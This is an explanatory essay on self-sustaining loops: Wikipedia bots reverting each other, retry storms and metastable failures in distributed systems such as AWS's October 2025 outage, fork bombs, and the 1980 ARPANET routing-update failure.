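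The three measures are less suited to finding loops because they describe a pair of bots across a whole edition, not on a single page. Over the years, two bots that do the same job will overwrite some of each other's work, for example one on the article about Estonia and the other on the article about Niels Bohr. In these measures, that looks like a long conflict even if neither bot ever returns to a page the other has corrected.

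### The Japan–United States redirect

Geiger and Halfaker repeated the study for seven editions, extended it to the end of 2016, and counted exchanges page by page. With a list of 6,522 current and former bot accounts, they found 924,945 cases of one bot reverting another. Of these, 561,936 were in articles:

| What happened on the page | Reverts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The other bot never reverted back | 528,104 | 93.9% |
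| The other bot reverted back once | 25,528 | 4.5% |
| The exchange had more than two reverts | 8,304 | 1.48% |

The median revert in an article undid an edit that was 62 days old. On English Wikipedia the median was 138 days.

Many of these reverts were repairs to redirects, which are pages that contain no article and only forward readers to the current title. The first study's team gave journalists an example involving two bots, Xqbot and DarknessBot, and the redirect "Japan-United States relations", spelled with an ordinary hyphen. When somebody renames the article again, the redirect points to another redirect. Bots fix these chains. If A leads to B and B leads to C, they make A lead straight to C.

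| Date | What an editor did | Where the hyphenated page then led |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July 2008 | Renamed the article with a longer dash | To the title with the longer dash |
| 15 February 2009 | Put spaces around the dash | Xqbot changed it to the spaced title |
| 15 September 2009 | Removed the spaces | DarknessBot changed it back to the unspaced title |

DarknessBot's edit restored the exact text from July 2008, so by the usual test it reverted Xqbot. But both bots were running the same code for the same purpose, and either would have made the other's edit in its place. The only disagreement was among people, who were following a style guide that had apparently changed in the meantime. DarknessBot also corrected 24 other redirects to the article within a few minutes, and each of those edits counted as a revert too, so one person's opinion about a dash led to 25 apparent conflicts between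 bots.

This was not a loop either, because neither bot's edit gave the other anything to do. Without another renaming, both would have left the page alone indefinitely. A useful test for a loop is whether the bots would keep reverting each other if all human editing stopped. The revert log doesn't show this, because it records what changed but not why.

Other routine bot work also shows up as reverts. When an administrator locks a page against editing, one bot adds a notice and another removes it when the lock expires. On the page where English Wikipedia collects reports of vandals, some bots add names and others remove them after an administrator has dealt with the case. That page accounts for 54,946 reverts, about 6 per cent of the total.

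The largest burst of reverts came from Addbot, which removed old language links after Wikidata had made them redundant. Between 5 and 25 March 2013, it undid 146,614 edits by other bots on English Wikipedia. The Bot Approvals Group had discussed and approved the task within two days of the bot owner's application on 14 February. If conflict were measured only by reverts, this well-planned cleanup would count as the worst bot conflict on record.

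Geiger and Halfaker used edit summaries, the short comments that editors attach to their changes, to find out how typical these cases were. Bots on the English edition must leave informative summaries. The researchers wrote more than 60 search patterns to identify different kinds of work and checked random samples to see whether each pattern matched the right edits. Repairing redirects and maintaining links between languages made up 95.8 per cent of the reverts in articles.

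They gave two estimates for real conflict. The cautious one is at most 4 per cent, which includes all the reverts they had identified as fights, those whose summaries mentioned a revert, and those they could not classify. For the other, they kept only reverts made within 180 days by pairs of bots that had reverted each other more than once on the same page. About 30,600 reverts met these criteria, but most were link maintenance. The remaining 3,007 are about 0.5 per cent of all bot–bot reverts in articles.

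### Loops that did happen

Some bots repeatedly undid each other's work. *Exploring the pages with the most reverts per page*, a copy of the researchers' data notebook on notebook.community, gives dates and counts for the longest exchanges on English Wikipedia.

| Bots | Reverts on one page | Period | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathbot and FrescoBot | 41 | April 2010 to October 2012 | 23 days |
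| ListeriaBot and Yobot | 39 | April to August 2016 | 3 days |
| AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II | 41 | 2 to 7 July 2016 | 3 hours |
| 28bot and AnomieBOT | 15 | 19 December 2012 | 10 minutes |

**Mathbot and FrescoBot.** Mathbot maintained alphabetical lists of mathematicians. It wrote each entry as a link with two parts, the article's title and the name shown to readers. For Xenocrates, who has only one name, the two parts were the same. FrescoBot, which tidied links, removed the repetition. Mathbot put it back in its daily update, and FrescoBot removed it again on its next run, a month or two later.

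Each bot reverted the other about 20 times. Geiger and Halfaker write at one point that it was 41 times each, but the notebook counts both directions together. Over 30 months, that is one round every six weeks, which fits FrescoBot's schedule. Both versions of the link look the same to a reader, which may be why nobody noticed for more than two years. The bot's developer fixed the problem after somebody raised it on a discussion page. On five of the lists, the last recorded revert falls within the same three minutes of 17 October 2012.

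The exchange that lasted longest was on the list for the letter X, perhaps partly because researchers detect reverts by matching hashes of the whole page. Few mathematicians have names beginning with X, so the rest of the page rarely changed and the hashes kept matching. On lists where Mathbot often added new names, the same exchange would have been harder to detect.

Mathbot also clashed with bots that corrected links to redirects and to disambiguation pages, which list several articles with similar titles. This time the developers disagreed too. Mathbot's developer found the links useful and wanted an exception, while the other bots' developers pointed to Wikipedia's guidelines. Dozens of people joined the discussion, which took two months and 17,500 words. They agreed that Mathbot would follow the guidelines in the public lists and keep separate lists for the mathematics volunteers.

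AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages, including 41 times on an article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic. Cyberbot II was supposed to find references with dead links and add links to archived copies, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT, whose job was to repair broken references, restored the missing part, and Cyberbot II deleted it again. Geiger and Halfaker say the reverts took four days, though the notebook's timestamps span slightly more than five.

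On several other pages the exchange had begun on 23 April, more than two months earlier. Cyberbot II labelled each deletion "Rescuing 1 sources", so anyone who skimmed the edit summaries would have thought both bots were repairing references. Several Wikipedia editors eventually reported the problem to Cyberbot II's developer, who switched it off, fixed the bug, restarted the bot and posted an explanation. AnomieBOT was working correctly, but without its edits the bug would have caused only one bad edit per page.

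RussBot and Cydebot undid each other's edits even though neither had a bug. Wikipedia sorts articles into categories, and when a category's page redirected to another category, RussBot moved the articles there. On 20 August 2009, editors decided to rename "Super NES games" to "Super Nintendo Entertainment System games". An administrator told Cydebot to move the articles to the longer name but forgot to remove the redirect from the longer name to the shorter one. RussBot followed the redirect and moved the articles back, and Cydebot moved them to the longer name again.

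RussBot's developer was watching the bot closely and soon noticed the loop. The developer ended it by removing the redirect, without changing either program, and suggested to Cydebot's developer a way to prevent a repeat.

In the fastest exchange in the table, AnomieBOT added an empty reference tag to a page, and 28bot, which removes test edits by newcomers, misidentified the tag as a test edit and undid it. This happened 15 times in under two and a half hours. Wikipedia bots can therefore loop almost as quickly as some email responders if both bots check a page often.

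### What remains of the dispute

Geiger and Halfaker show convincingly that a count of reverts doesn't measure conflict. The averages of 105, 185 and 24 mostly reflect how much link maintenance the bots did, so they aren't evidence that bots fought on anything like that scale. The claim that owners had no formal way to coordinate is also too strong, because English Wikipedia's approval process dates from 2004. In every real conflict that Geiger and Halfaker examined, Wikipedia's own editors had already found and solved the problem.

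The first study's more modest findings hold up better. Bots responded to each other slowly, and some pairs kept reverting each other for years without anyone noticing. Mathbot and FrescoBot were approved, did useful jobs and had owners who didn't disagree about that link, yet they undid each other's work for two and a half years. Tsvetkova and colleagues had this kind of case in mind, but it is much rarer than their numbers suggested.

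The estimate of 0.5 per cent may understate how common loops are. The notebook describes Xqbot and another bot, WikitanvirBot, fighting over links to the Hindi edition because of a known bug. They reverted each other 11 times on one page between March and June 2011. Such edits have the same summaries as ordinary link maintenance, so the final classification appears to have counted them as routine. According to the notebook, most exchanges of more than two edits on a single page are fights. If that were true of all 8,304 such reverts in the seven editions, the share would be closer to 1.5 per cent, which is still small.

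Both researchers had edited Wikipedia for more than ten years, and Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs it. This experience made them much better at interpreting the logs, and perhaps more inclined to see good order in them. They say their ability to investigate other languages was limited. In the filtered data, 1,722 of the 1,732 reverts they identified as belonging to fights were on English Wikipedia, and the other ten were on German. It seems more likely that they missed loops among Spanish, French and Japanese bots than that there were none.

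Tsvetkova and Yasseri, who co-wrote the first study, largely accept the correction in *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a review written with two colleagues. The review says that back-and-forth reverts between bots rarely indicate direct conflict and are mostly routine maintenance, or reflect disputes between owners. But *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (Yasseri, 2025) returns to the original account and doesn't mention the replication. The chapter repeats that pairs of bots reverted each other for years without human intervention. It also presents the sevenfold difference between Portuguese and German bots as a sign of cultural differences, although the 2017 paper had said that the difference disappears after accounting for how much the bots edit.

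There is little newer data. In a 2021 student project, *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, Newcomb and Mangane examined four bots on English Wikipedia over three weeks in January 2019 and found malfunctions but no conflict between bots. Many of the reverts were bots updating their own lists. Others came from people who undid a bot's edit along with a human one, which accounted for 93 per cent of the AnomieBOT edits that people reverted in articles. But the students counted only reverts made within 24 hours, so they would have missed any exchange at the monthly pace that Tsvetkova and colleagues found typical.

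Wikidata is the obvious place to look next because the work of the old language-link bots moved there. In 2017, Tsvetkova and colleagues suggested looking there, but nobody seems to have published a count of bots reverting each other on Wikidata. Farda Sarbas (2024) compiled a dataset from Wikidata's edit history to study how bots affect the diversity of its content, and the dataset might also help with such a count.

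Studying how bots undo each other's edits requires knowing which accounts are bots. Even for English Wikipedia, *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* could match only 1,710 of the 2,164 listed bots to a user ID. On Wikidata, some bots may be editing under accounts that the records treat as human. *Machines in the Margins* (2025) cites an analysis by Hall and colleagues that looked for such edits. If two of these accounts were undoing each other's work, the log would show their reverts as human edits.

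## Retries that keep an overloaded system down

Two Wikipedia bots can undo each other's edits for years because a few extra edits add almost no load to the site. A loop does more damage when it uses up a scarce resource, such as a server's capacity to answer requests. Retries, in which a program repeats a failed request, often cause this.

### Why programs retry

A program that gets no answer over a network usually can't tell why. The request may have been lost, the server may have crashed, or the answer may be late. So the program waits for a set time, called a timeout, and then tries again. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, an engineering guide in the Amazon Builders' Library, lists timeouts and retries among the essential tools for tolerating faults.

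Retries work well against isolated faults. If one request in a hundred fails at random, allowing up to three attempts reduces failures to one in a million and adds only about 1 per cent to the traffic. But if requests fail because the server is overloaded, retries add to the load. When 90 per cent of attempts fail, a program that tries up to three times makes 2.71 attempts per request on average.

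Large services often retry at several layers. The attempts at each layer multiply, as *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, explains. Suppose a phone app calls a web server, the web server calls an account service, and the account service queries a database, with each caller trying up to three times. If the database keeps failing, the account service queries it three times per call. The web server calls the account service three times, which makes nine queries, and the app's three attempts bring the total to 27. With four attempts per layer, the total would be 64.

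Google also works through an example with a single layer. A server can handle 10,000 requests a second and rejects the rest, and 10,100 new ones arrive each second, an excess of 1 per cent. The 100 rejected requests come back a second later on top of the next 10,100, so 200 fail, then 300. Google's sample program gives up on a request after ten attempts. If rejections are random and use none of the server's capacity, the total should level off at about 27,000 requests a second, or 2.7 times what the server can handle, because at that point 100 requests a second run out of attempts.

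Retries keep a system down, though, only if failed requests also use up capacity. If rejections used none, the server would still answer 10,000 requests a second throughout, and the backlog would clear once new requests fell to 9,000 a second. Google warns that the backlog may not clear if the server uses a lot of capacity on requests that then fail, or if servers crash under the load. When only a tenth of the servers are healthy at any time, the load may have to drop to about 1,000 requests a second before the rest can restart and stay up.

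### Stable, vulnerable and stuck

Bronson and colleagues describe the general pattern in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). A system is stable if its load is low enough for it to recover from any temporary overload. A vulnerable system works normally, but a trigger can push it into a metastable failure, in which it does very little useful work. Haeberlen points out in *Modeling Metastability* (2025) that in an ordinary overload, throughput recovers when the shock ends.

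Their example is a web application that queries a database. The database can answer 300 queries a second, and the application retries every failed query once. Suppose 280 new queries arrive each second, the application waits one second for each answer, and a network fault then holds up all queries for ten seconds.

When the network recovers, 2,800 queries reach the database at once, and it needs more than nine seconds to answer them. By then most of them have timed out. New queries join the end of the queue, wait longer than a second, and also time out, so the application repeats them too. The database now receives 560 queries a second and answers 300, so its backlog grows by 260 every second. It is working at full speed, but its answers arrive after the queries have timed out. In *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, Brooker calls such a system "Up, but down".

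The network is already working, so repairing it would change nothing. The long queue makes answers late, late answers cause retries, and the retries keep the queue long. Without retries, the queue would shrink by 20 queries a second, and the database would clear the 2,800 in 140 seconds.

With retries, the outcome depends on how many new queries arrive while the database is stuck:

| New queries per second | Total with retries | Change in backlog per second | Time to clear 3,000 queries |
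|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | −100 | 30 seconds |
| 140 | 280 | −20 | 2.5 minutes |
| 150 | 300 | 0 | Never |
| 200 | 400 | +100 | Never |
| 280 | 560 | +260 | Never |

The limit is 150 because retries can at most double the load, and twice 150 is 300. Between 150 and 300, the database is vulnerable. It may run there for months without trouble, but a long enough interruption can leave it stuck. The limit of 150 assumes that a late query takes the database as much work as a timely one. If the database could quickly discard queries that nobody was waiting for, it would be safe at a higher load.

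Huang and colleagues generalise the calculation. If C is the normal capacity, a the largest factor by which the system's reactions can multiply the load, and b the largest factor by which they can reduce its capacity, the system is certain to recover from any trigger as long as its normal load is below

C / (a × b)

Here a is 2 and b is 1, so the limit is 150 queries a second. If three layers of retries could turn each request into 27 queries, the limit would be about 11 queries a second, and with no cap on retries, no load is safe.

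Unlike an exchange between two email responders, this loop needs ordinary traffic from outside and would end if all the users left. The overload is the part that sustains itself, since the system can no longer keep up with the 280 queries a second that it handled without trouble before the fault.

Operators usually accept the vulnerable state because staying below 150 requests a second would leave half the database idle. Huang and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a cache (a store of recent answers) handles 90 per cent of requests. A database that can handle 300 requests a second can then support a site that receives 3,000, but if the cache fails, the database receives ten times what it can handle. In *It Is OK to Be Metastable*, Charapko (2024) calls avoiding the vulnerable state a naive solution that is sometimes impossible. Charapko also co-wrote the 2021 paper and the survey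 by Huang and colleagues.

### Twenty-two incidents

Bronson and colleagues drew on simplified versions of failures at Facebook and gave no figures on how common the pattern was. To find out, Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports, looking for a temporary trigger, a reaction that added to the problem, and a failure that outlasted the trigger. They found 21 cases and added one from Twitter, where some of them worked, for a total of 22 at 11 organisations. Google, Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's cloud computing business (AWS) had four each. The four at AWS made up 27 per cent of its 15 major outages in a decade.

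Retries were by far the most common sustaining effect, appearing in twelve of the 21 public cases. Huang and colleagues put the share at more than half and name eleven incidents, but their list of cases also gives retries as the sustaining effect of a twelfth, the AWS outage of December 2021.

One of the twelve doesn't fit the researchers' own definition, because the database cluster, running at 10 to 30 per cent of its capacity, recovered by itself as soon as the trigger was gone. Without it the share is eleven of 20, still more than half. The researchers also mark several cases as only plausible because the reports leave out details.

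About 45 per cent of the triggers were engineers' errors or hidden bugs, and around 35 per cent of incidents involved a surge in load. In more than half of the incidents, operators had to reduce the load to recover, for example by dropping requests. Some restarted servers to empty their queues. In the database example, a restart would remove the backlog at once, and the database could again handle the 280 new queries a second.

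The survey can't show how often such failures happen. AWS promises a public report only for problems with broad and significant effects on customers, and smaller ones rarely leave a public record. The 27 per cent therefore applies to very large outages. It may be high because loops prolong outages, and long outages are more likely to lead to a report.

### Loops that need no retries

The Twitter case shows that a system can get stuck without any retries. The service ran on Java, which periodically searches memory for data no longer in use and frees it, a process called garbage collection. A longer queue of requests puts more data in memory, so garbage collection takes more processor time. This slows the handling of requests, and the queue grows further.

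Engineers had increased the load to test how the service would handle a peak. The load peaked about 48 minutes into the recording, and the share of successful requests began to fall. Operators reduced the load at 83 minutes and again at 106. By then the load was more than 20 per cent lower than before the peak, but the queue was over 50 per cent longer and garbage collection was still busier. The success rate stopped falling only after the operators removed enough load, and it stayed below the service's target until they restarted the service. The incident set off internal alerts but was far from an outage, so it would not have appeared in a survey of public reports.

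These measurements show only that queues and garbage collection rose together. To test the cause, Huang and colleagues wrote a small Java program that only allocated memory for each request. They paused it while requests piled up, then let it continue. After a long enough pause, the program never caught up, and at higher request rates a shorter pause was enough to cause this. More memory made the program less vulnerable but did not remove the problem.

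The researchers also reproduced a loop involving a cache. The application looks for an item in the cache first. If the item isn't there, the application queries the database and stores the answer in the cache. When the researchers deleted the most popular items from the cache, the extra queries slowed the database so much that answers arrived after the timeout. The application then stored nothing, so the next request for the same item went to the database too. Raising the timeout from one second to two made the system less vulnerable but delayed the detection of real faults. The researchers counted the system as stuck if it had not recovered within an hour, though they expected it to recover eventually if an occasional answer still reached the cache.

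The retry experiment used a MongoDB database on three servers, with a client that waited three seconds for each answer and retried up to four times. Temporarily cutting the main server's processor time triggered the failure.

| Processor time cut | Duration | Normal load (requests per second) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Stuck |
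| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that got stuck, the client's attempts rose to about 20,000 a second, while successful requests fell by 90 per cent to about 600 a second. A difference of one second or two percentage points determined whether the database recovered, although the boundary would probably shift a little from run to run. Surviving a nine-second slowdown is therefore little evidence that a system would survive a ten-second one.

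### Predicting which systems can get stuck

Testing a service for this weakness takes a lot of work, because whether it gets stuck depends on the combination of load, timeout, number of retries, queue length and trigger. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) presents a series of tools, developed at Amazon, that narrow down which combinations to test. First, a mathematical model shows within milliseconds which combinations of queue length and waiting retries tend to get worse. A simulation then checks the suspicious ones in minutes, and an emulator on real cloud servers takes hours. Engineers stress-test the actual service only after these steps.

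In one simulation, a server could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 5. The client waited five seconds for an answer and retried up to five times. The load rose to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned to 5. When the queue could hold 150 requests, the server was still overloaded half an hour later, even though new requests took up only half its capacity. The server recovered when the queue could hold only 35.

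The queue limits explain the difference. The longer queue made the failure possible, even though it looks like a safety margin. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to work through, three times as long as the client waits, so the server spends its time on requests that have already timed out. Each new request can lead to six attempts, or 30 a second overall, which is enough to keep the queue full. A queue of 35 takes at most 3.5 seconds, so the server rejects whatever doesn't fit but answers the requests it accepts before they time out.

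*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) sets out the mathematics behind the first tool. It models the system as a random process that tracks the number of requests at the server and the number waiting to be retried. Such a system is metastable if it can settle into two or more states and is likely to take much longer to leave each one than it took to reach it. By this definition, a stuck system may recover by chance, but perhaps only after a day of lost business.

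In the paper's main example, a server with a capacity of 10 requests a second receives 9.5, waits are limited to nine seconds, and clients retry three times. A surge lasting 200 seconds fills the queue to about 100 requests. Without retries, the server would catch up by half a request a second on average and need about 200 seconds to empty the queue. With retries, the queue is still full after 600 seconds. The paper also shows that the standard model of a single queue has no metastable state. The queue tends to either empty or grow, depending only on whether requests arrive faster than the server handles them. This may be why queueing theorists had studied the problem so little.

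Reducing the load from 9.5 to 8 requests a second was enough for a quick recovery. Here a queue of 100 takes ten seconds to clear, barely more than the nine-second timeout, so a slightly shorter queue probably let requests finish in time. The formula of Huang and colleagues covers the worst case, and for a system that can make four attempts per request, it guarantees recovery only below 2.5 requests a second. An operator who followed it during an outage might turn away many more users than necessary.

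The tools have limits that their developers acknowledge. The simulations covered at most three connected services, and one emulated failure produced 20 per cent more retries than the simulation predicted. Isaacs and colleagues say that the models have little practical value until a test on the real system confirms their results.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Part of AWS got stuck in this way in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) describes an outage that lasted from 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October until 2:20 pm the next day. It started with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on.

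Several copies of a program kept DynamoDB's entries in the Domain Name System up to date. One copy was running unusually slowly and overwrote a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy was deleting old lists at the same moment and deleted this one too. That left DynamoDB in that region with no addresses, and the automation couldn't repair the entry. Engineers restored it by 2:25 am, and within 15 minutes customers could reach DynamoDB again.

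By then, the outage had also disrupted DropletWorkflow Manager (DWFM), which manages the physical servers that run AWS customers' virtual machines. DWFM holds a lease on each server, a temporary claim that it must renew by checking the server every few minutes. These checks need DynamoDB, so they failed during the outage and the leases gradually expired. Existing virtual machines kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

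When DynamoDB came back, DWFM tried to renew the leases across the region. There were so many leases that attempts timed out before finishing, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS writes that DWFM had entered "congestive collapse" and could make no progress. The engineers had no established procedure for this. After trying several other measures, they limited incoming work at 4:14 am and began restarting selected DWFM machines, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 am DWFM had leases on all the servers, three hours after the original fault was repaired.

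This closely fits the definition of a metastable failure, although AWS doesn't use the term. The trigger was gone at 2:25 am, but the backlog of attempts kept DWFM from finishing any useful number of them. Nobody can say how long this would have lasted, because the engineers intervened.

It is less clear whether later parts of the outage were self-sustaining. The system that sends network settings to new virtual machines had its own backlog, but AWS describes only a delay. Some new machines then failed their health checks because their settings hadn't arrived, passed the next check, and failed again. The changing results overloaded the health checks, and working capacity was automatically taken out of service. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 am by turning off the automatic removal, an hour before network settings were arriving at normal speed again. This may have been a second self-sustaining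 loop, or the late settings may have been driving it throughout.

### Is the loop the root cause?

AWS names the fault in the address system as the root cause of the DynamoDB disruption. Bronson and colleagues would presumably blame the loop instead and treat the fault as an incidental trigger. Brooker considers their view important but uncontroversial, and thinks they overstate how new their ideas are, because control engineers and operations researchers have long known about similar problems.

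The DWFM collapse supports their argument. The address fault affected DWFM only because it cut off DynamoDB long enough for many leases to run out. A power failure or a bad software update could have done the same. Repairing the address system would not make DWFM less likely to collapse after another long interruption.

Retries sustained two outages at Spotify in the spring of 2013. The first followed a load spike and a policy failure, and the second a surge from an unexpected dependency between services. At Twitter, the garbage-collection problem recurred many times.

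But the loop explains only part of the October outage. The outage started only because a fault left DynamoDB without addresses. Customers couldn't reach it for more than two and a half hours, and no change to DWFM would have prevented that. Without the loop, the outage would probably have been much shorter for anyone who needed new virtual machines.

The size of the trigger matters too. In the MongoDB experiment, the same loop was present in all four runs but took hold in only one. Huang and colleagues prove, within their model, that a system can't suffer a metastable failure if its triggers never overload it. Charapko lists "trigger-resistant design" among three pillars for running vulnerable systems.

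Farahbakhsh and colleagues go further and argue that the loop alone is not enough to cause a failure. They distinguish the failure from a metastable fault, a cycle in which each component can disturb the next while trying to correct itself. They prove that, under their assumptions, the failure cannot happen without the fault. Whether the fault leads to a failure depends on the order in which the components do their work.

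In one model, a server can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. The client retries every four steps until it gets an answer. After a long surge, most of the queue consists of retries for requests the server has already answered, and the server uses its capacity to answer them again. The server recovers if it handles new requests before retries, even with the same load, capacity and retry rule.

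The same paper gives the oscillating servers at the gaming platform as a counterexample to earlier work, which treats every metastable failure as an overload. When several servers there crashed, the others became overloaded and were late in reporting that they were running. The manager treated them as crashed too, put them to sleep and woke replacements. Servers went to sleep immediately but took time to wake, so even fewer were left to handle the load, and these also failed to report on time. The replacements became overloaded in turn once they were awake.

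An operator would have seen the number of active servers rise and fall rather than a steady drop in successful requests. But overload was still part of the loop, so the example extends the earlier account more than it refutes it. The proposed remedy again changes the timing, by having the manager delay each sleep command until the replacements have had time to wake up. Farahbakhsh and colleagues proved that this works in a model of the system but did not report a trial on the platform itself.

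The "root cause" of an outage can therefore mean either the trigger that started it or the loop and order of work that kept it going. Engineers can do more to prevent the next outage by fixing the loop, since nobody can list every possible trigger. AWS planned to fix both. It switched off the faulty address automation worldwide until it could correct the fault, announced new tests of DWFM's recovery, and planned to limit incoming work by queue length in the system that distributes network settings.

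Engineers who misunderstand a loop can make it stronger. In June 2014, servers of SimpleDB, an AWS database, overloaded a central locking service with retries and then gave up, which took them out of service. AWS's engineers concluded that the servers should have kept trying. About a year later, DynamoDB, another AWS database, had a similar failure in which the servers did keep retrying. Huang and colleagues don't show that the engineers' earlier conclusion caused this outage, but acting on it would have made a repeat at SimpleDB worse. After Spotify's first outage, engineers made the software record more detail about failed requests to help them understand the problem. In the second outage, writing those records added work to every retry.

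Ordinary performance figures encourage the same mistake. Brooker points out that adding retries lowers the daily error rate, so a team that reviews this figure every week will think it has improved the system. The harm appears only when a small outage turns into a retry storm. Engineers can limit retries with measures such as longer waits between attempts, retry budgets and circuit breakers, but on most days these measures leave the error rate unchanged or make it slightly worse.

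## Copies that make copies: fork bombs and the 1980 ARPANET failure

Unlike retry storms, some loops need no requests from users. A running program can start copies of itself, which start further copies until the machine has no room for more. Messages can multiply in a similar way if every machine that accepts one forwards several copies.

### One process becomes 32,768

A process is a running instance of a program. On Unix and similar systems such as Linux, a process usually starts another by asking the operating system for a copy of itself, an operation called a fork. The copy has the same program and data as the original, and both continue from the same point. The system returns a different number to each, so the program can check whether it is running as the original or the copy. Normally the copy then loads another program. For instance, when someone types a command to list files, the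 command interpreter forks and the copy becomes the listing program.

A fork bomb is a program that only forks. One process becomes two, both fork to make four, and after k rounds there are 2^k processes. Each fork leads to two more, one by the original and one by the copy, so the gain is 2.

Every process takes a slot in a table of limited size. A table with 32,768 (2^15) slots is full after 15 doublings. After 14 doublings, half the slots are still free, so someone watching the table would get little warning. A real machine already has other processes running, so the table fills slightly before the fifteenth doubling is complete.

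The number of processes doubles with each round, but the rounds get longer. If a machine with a single processor needs a tenth of a millisecond for each fork, it can make 10,000 copies a second, however many processes are waiting. Filling the process table takes 32,767 copies, or a little over three seconds, and the last round takes half of that time. The slots usually run out before memory does, because modern systems don't duplicate a process's data until the original or the copy changes it.

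### Why a full table is hard to clear

When the table is full, further forks fail, but the processes keep calling fork. If an operator ends one process, another soon copies itself into the free slot. Even ending half of the 32,768 processes sets the loop back by only one round. The operator has to stop all the copies before any can fork again.

This is difficult because most commands need a process of their own. The University of Washington's *Forkbomb Information* (2013), a page for students, notes that the kill command, which ends a process, requires a fork to run. Some command interpreters have a built-in version that doesn't, but the operator still needs the processes' ID numbers, and the program that lists them also needs a slot. With luck, a command gets a slot that another program has just freed.

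Restarting the machine ends the loop, because processes exist only while the machine is running. It also interrupts everyone else's work and destroys much of the evidence of what went wrong.

### Pranks and homework

If the stories are true, people wrote such programs on purpose quite early. The *wabbit* entry in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, describes a program reported around 1978 on an IBM System/360 at RPI (a university in New York State) and elsewhere. It made two copies of itself every time it ran and eventually crashed the system. According to the entry, it may have descended, "if only by inspiration", from RABBITS, a program reported in 1969 on a Burroughs 5500 at the University of Washington.

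The entry calls the later program "legendary", gives no author, witness or document for either program, and doesn't explain how either one copied itself. The entry is reasonable evidence that programmers told these stories, but the dates and places could easily be wrong. The 1969 program can't have been a fork bomb in the Unix sense, because work on Unix had only just begun.

Accidental fork bombs are better documented. In 2013 the University of Washington gave its operating systems course a separate Linux machine, named forkbomb, partly because staff expected students to set off fork bombs while debugging their assignments. The page describing the machine gives no count of such accidents, but they were apparently common enough to justify keeping students off machines that other people used.

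The error is easy to make. Suppose a student wants a program to start ten helper processes and writes a loop that forks ten times. Each copy should leave the loop and start work while the original continues. If the student forgets to make the copies leave, they keep forking too, and the program ends up with 2^10 = 1,024 processes instead of eleven. The doubling stops after the tenth round, but in a loop with no fixed number of rounds, it continues until the process slots run out.

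The operating system receives the same requests whether the author intended them or not. The course machine limited how many processes each user could run, so a runaway program slowed the system for everyone but locked out only the student who had started it. The page advised students to run their assignments in a session with a lower limit and to keep a second session open for stopping them.

### How the ARPANET spread its updates

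A fork bomb stays on one machine, and restarting that machine removes it. On 27 October 1980, a loop of copied messages disabled the whole ARPANET, and restarting a few machines did not stop it. By then, according to the technology magazine Motherboard, the network had grown from four nodes to a system that had thousands of users and extended into Europe. Its nodes were small computers called interface message processors (IMPs), which did the work of today's routers.

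To choose routes, every node needed to know which connections were working elsewhere, so each one sent out regular updates about its own connections. The others passed these on by a method called flooding. According to the University of Washington's *CSE 461* lecture slides on networks, a router forwards any update it doesn't already have to all its neighbours except the one that sent it. An update therefore crosses each line at most once in each direction.

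The number of copies grows quickly at first because a node with four neighbours turns one incoming copy into three. But soon most copies reach nodes that already have the update and ignore it. The gain drops below 1 and then to zero, which ends the flood.

For this to work, a node must be able to tell new updates from old ones. Each ARPANET node numbered its updates, and the other nodes kept only the newest one from each. The number had six bits, so it counted from 0 to 63 and then started again at 0. Motherboard reports that nodes sent an update every minute, which would restart the numbering about once an hour. If the nodes had always preferred the larger number, they would have rejected update 0 as older than update 63.

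They compared the numbers on a circle instead, much as people treat one o'clock as later than twelve. Perlman (1988), in *Network Layer Protocols With Byzantine Robustness*, a doctoral thesis on networks that withstand faulty nodes, writes out a rule of this kind. If the circle has n values, with n odd, then a is older than b if

|a − b| < n/2 and a < b, or |a − b| > n/2 and a > b

The newer number is the one that is less than half a circle ahead of the other. This rule works as long as all the versions in circulation lie within half a circle of each other. Designers make the circle large enough that a node would not normally use up half of its numbers while an old update is still travelling through the network.

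### 44, 40 and 8

On the day of the failure, three versions of one node's update, numbered 44, 40 and 8, were in the network at once.

| Counting forward | Steps | Version treated as newer |
|---|---|---|
| From 40 to 44 | 4 | 44 |
| From 8 to 40 | 32 | 40 |
| From 44 through 63 and 0 to 8 | 28 | 8 |

The steps add up to 64, a full turn of the circle. Version 44 displaced 40, 40 displaced 8, and 8 displaced 44, so no version was the newest. If only two of these versions had been circulating, one would have replaced the other everywhere and the traffic would have stopped.

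Suppose three nodes, P, Q and R, are connected to each other, and updates are travelling from P to Q, Q to R and R to P. Each node forwards an update only if it is newer than the one that node already has.

| Step | P has | Q has | R has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 44 | 40 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 44 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 8 | 44 |
| 3 | 44 | 40 | 8 |

In the first step, Q receives 44 from P, stores it in place of 40 and forwards it to R. At the same time, R replaces 8 with 40, and P replaces 44 with 8. After three steps every node has the version it started with, and the cycle begins again.

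The rule ensures that the versions always arrive in the right order. A node that has 8 can accept only 40, then only 44, then only 8 again. It forwards each version as it accepts it, so its neighbours receive them in the same order. Perlman notes that this is exactly the order in which a neighbour will treat each one as newer and forward it too.

In this triangle, each accepted update causes one more, so the gain is 1. A node with four neighbours sends three copies, and Perlman writes that the updates spread "like a virus". Nodes that already have the same version don't forward it, but the gain can still exceed 1 until the lines or the nodes' processors reach capacity.

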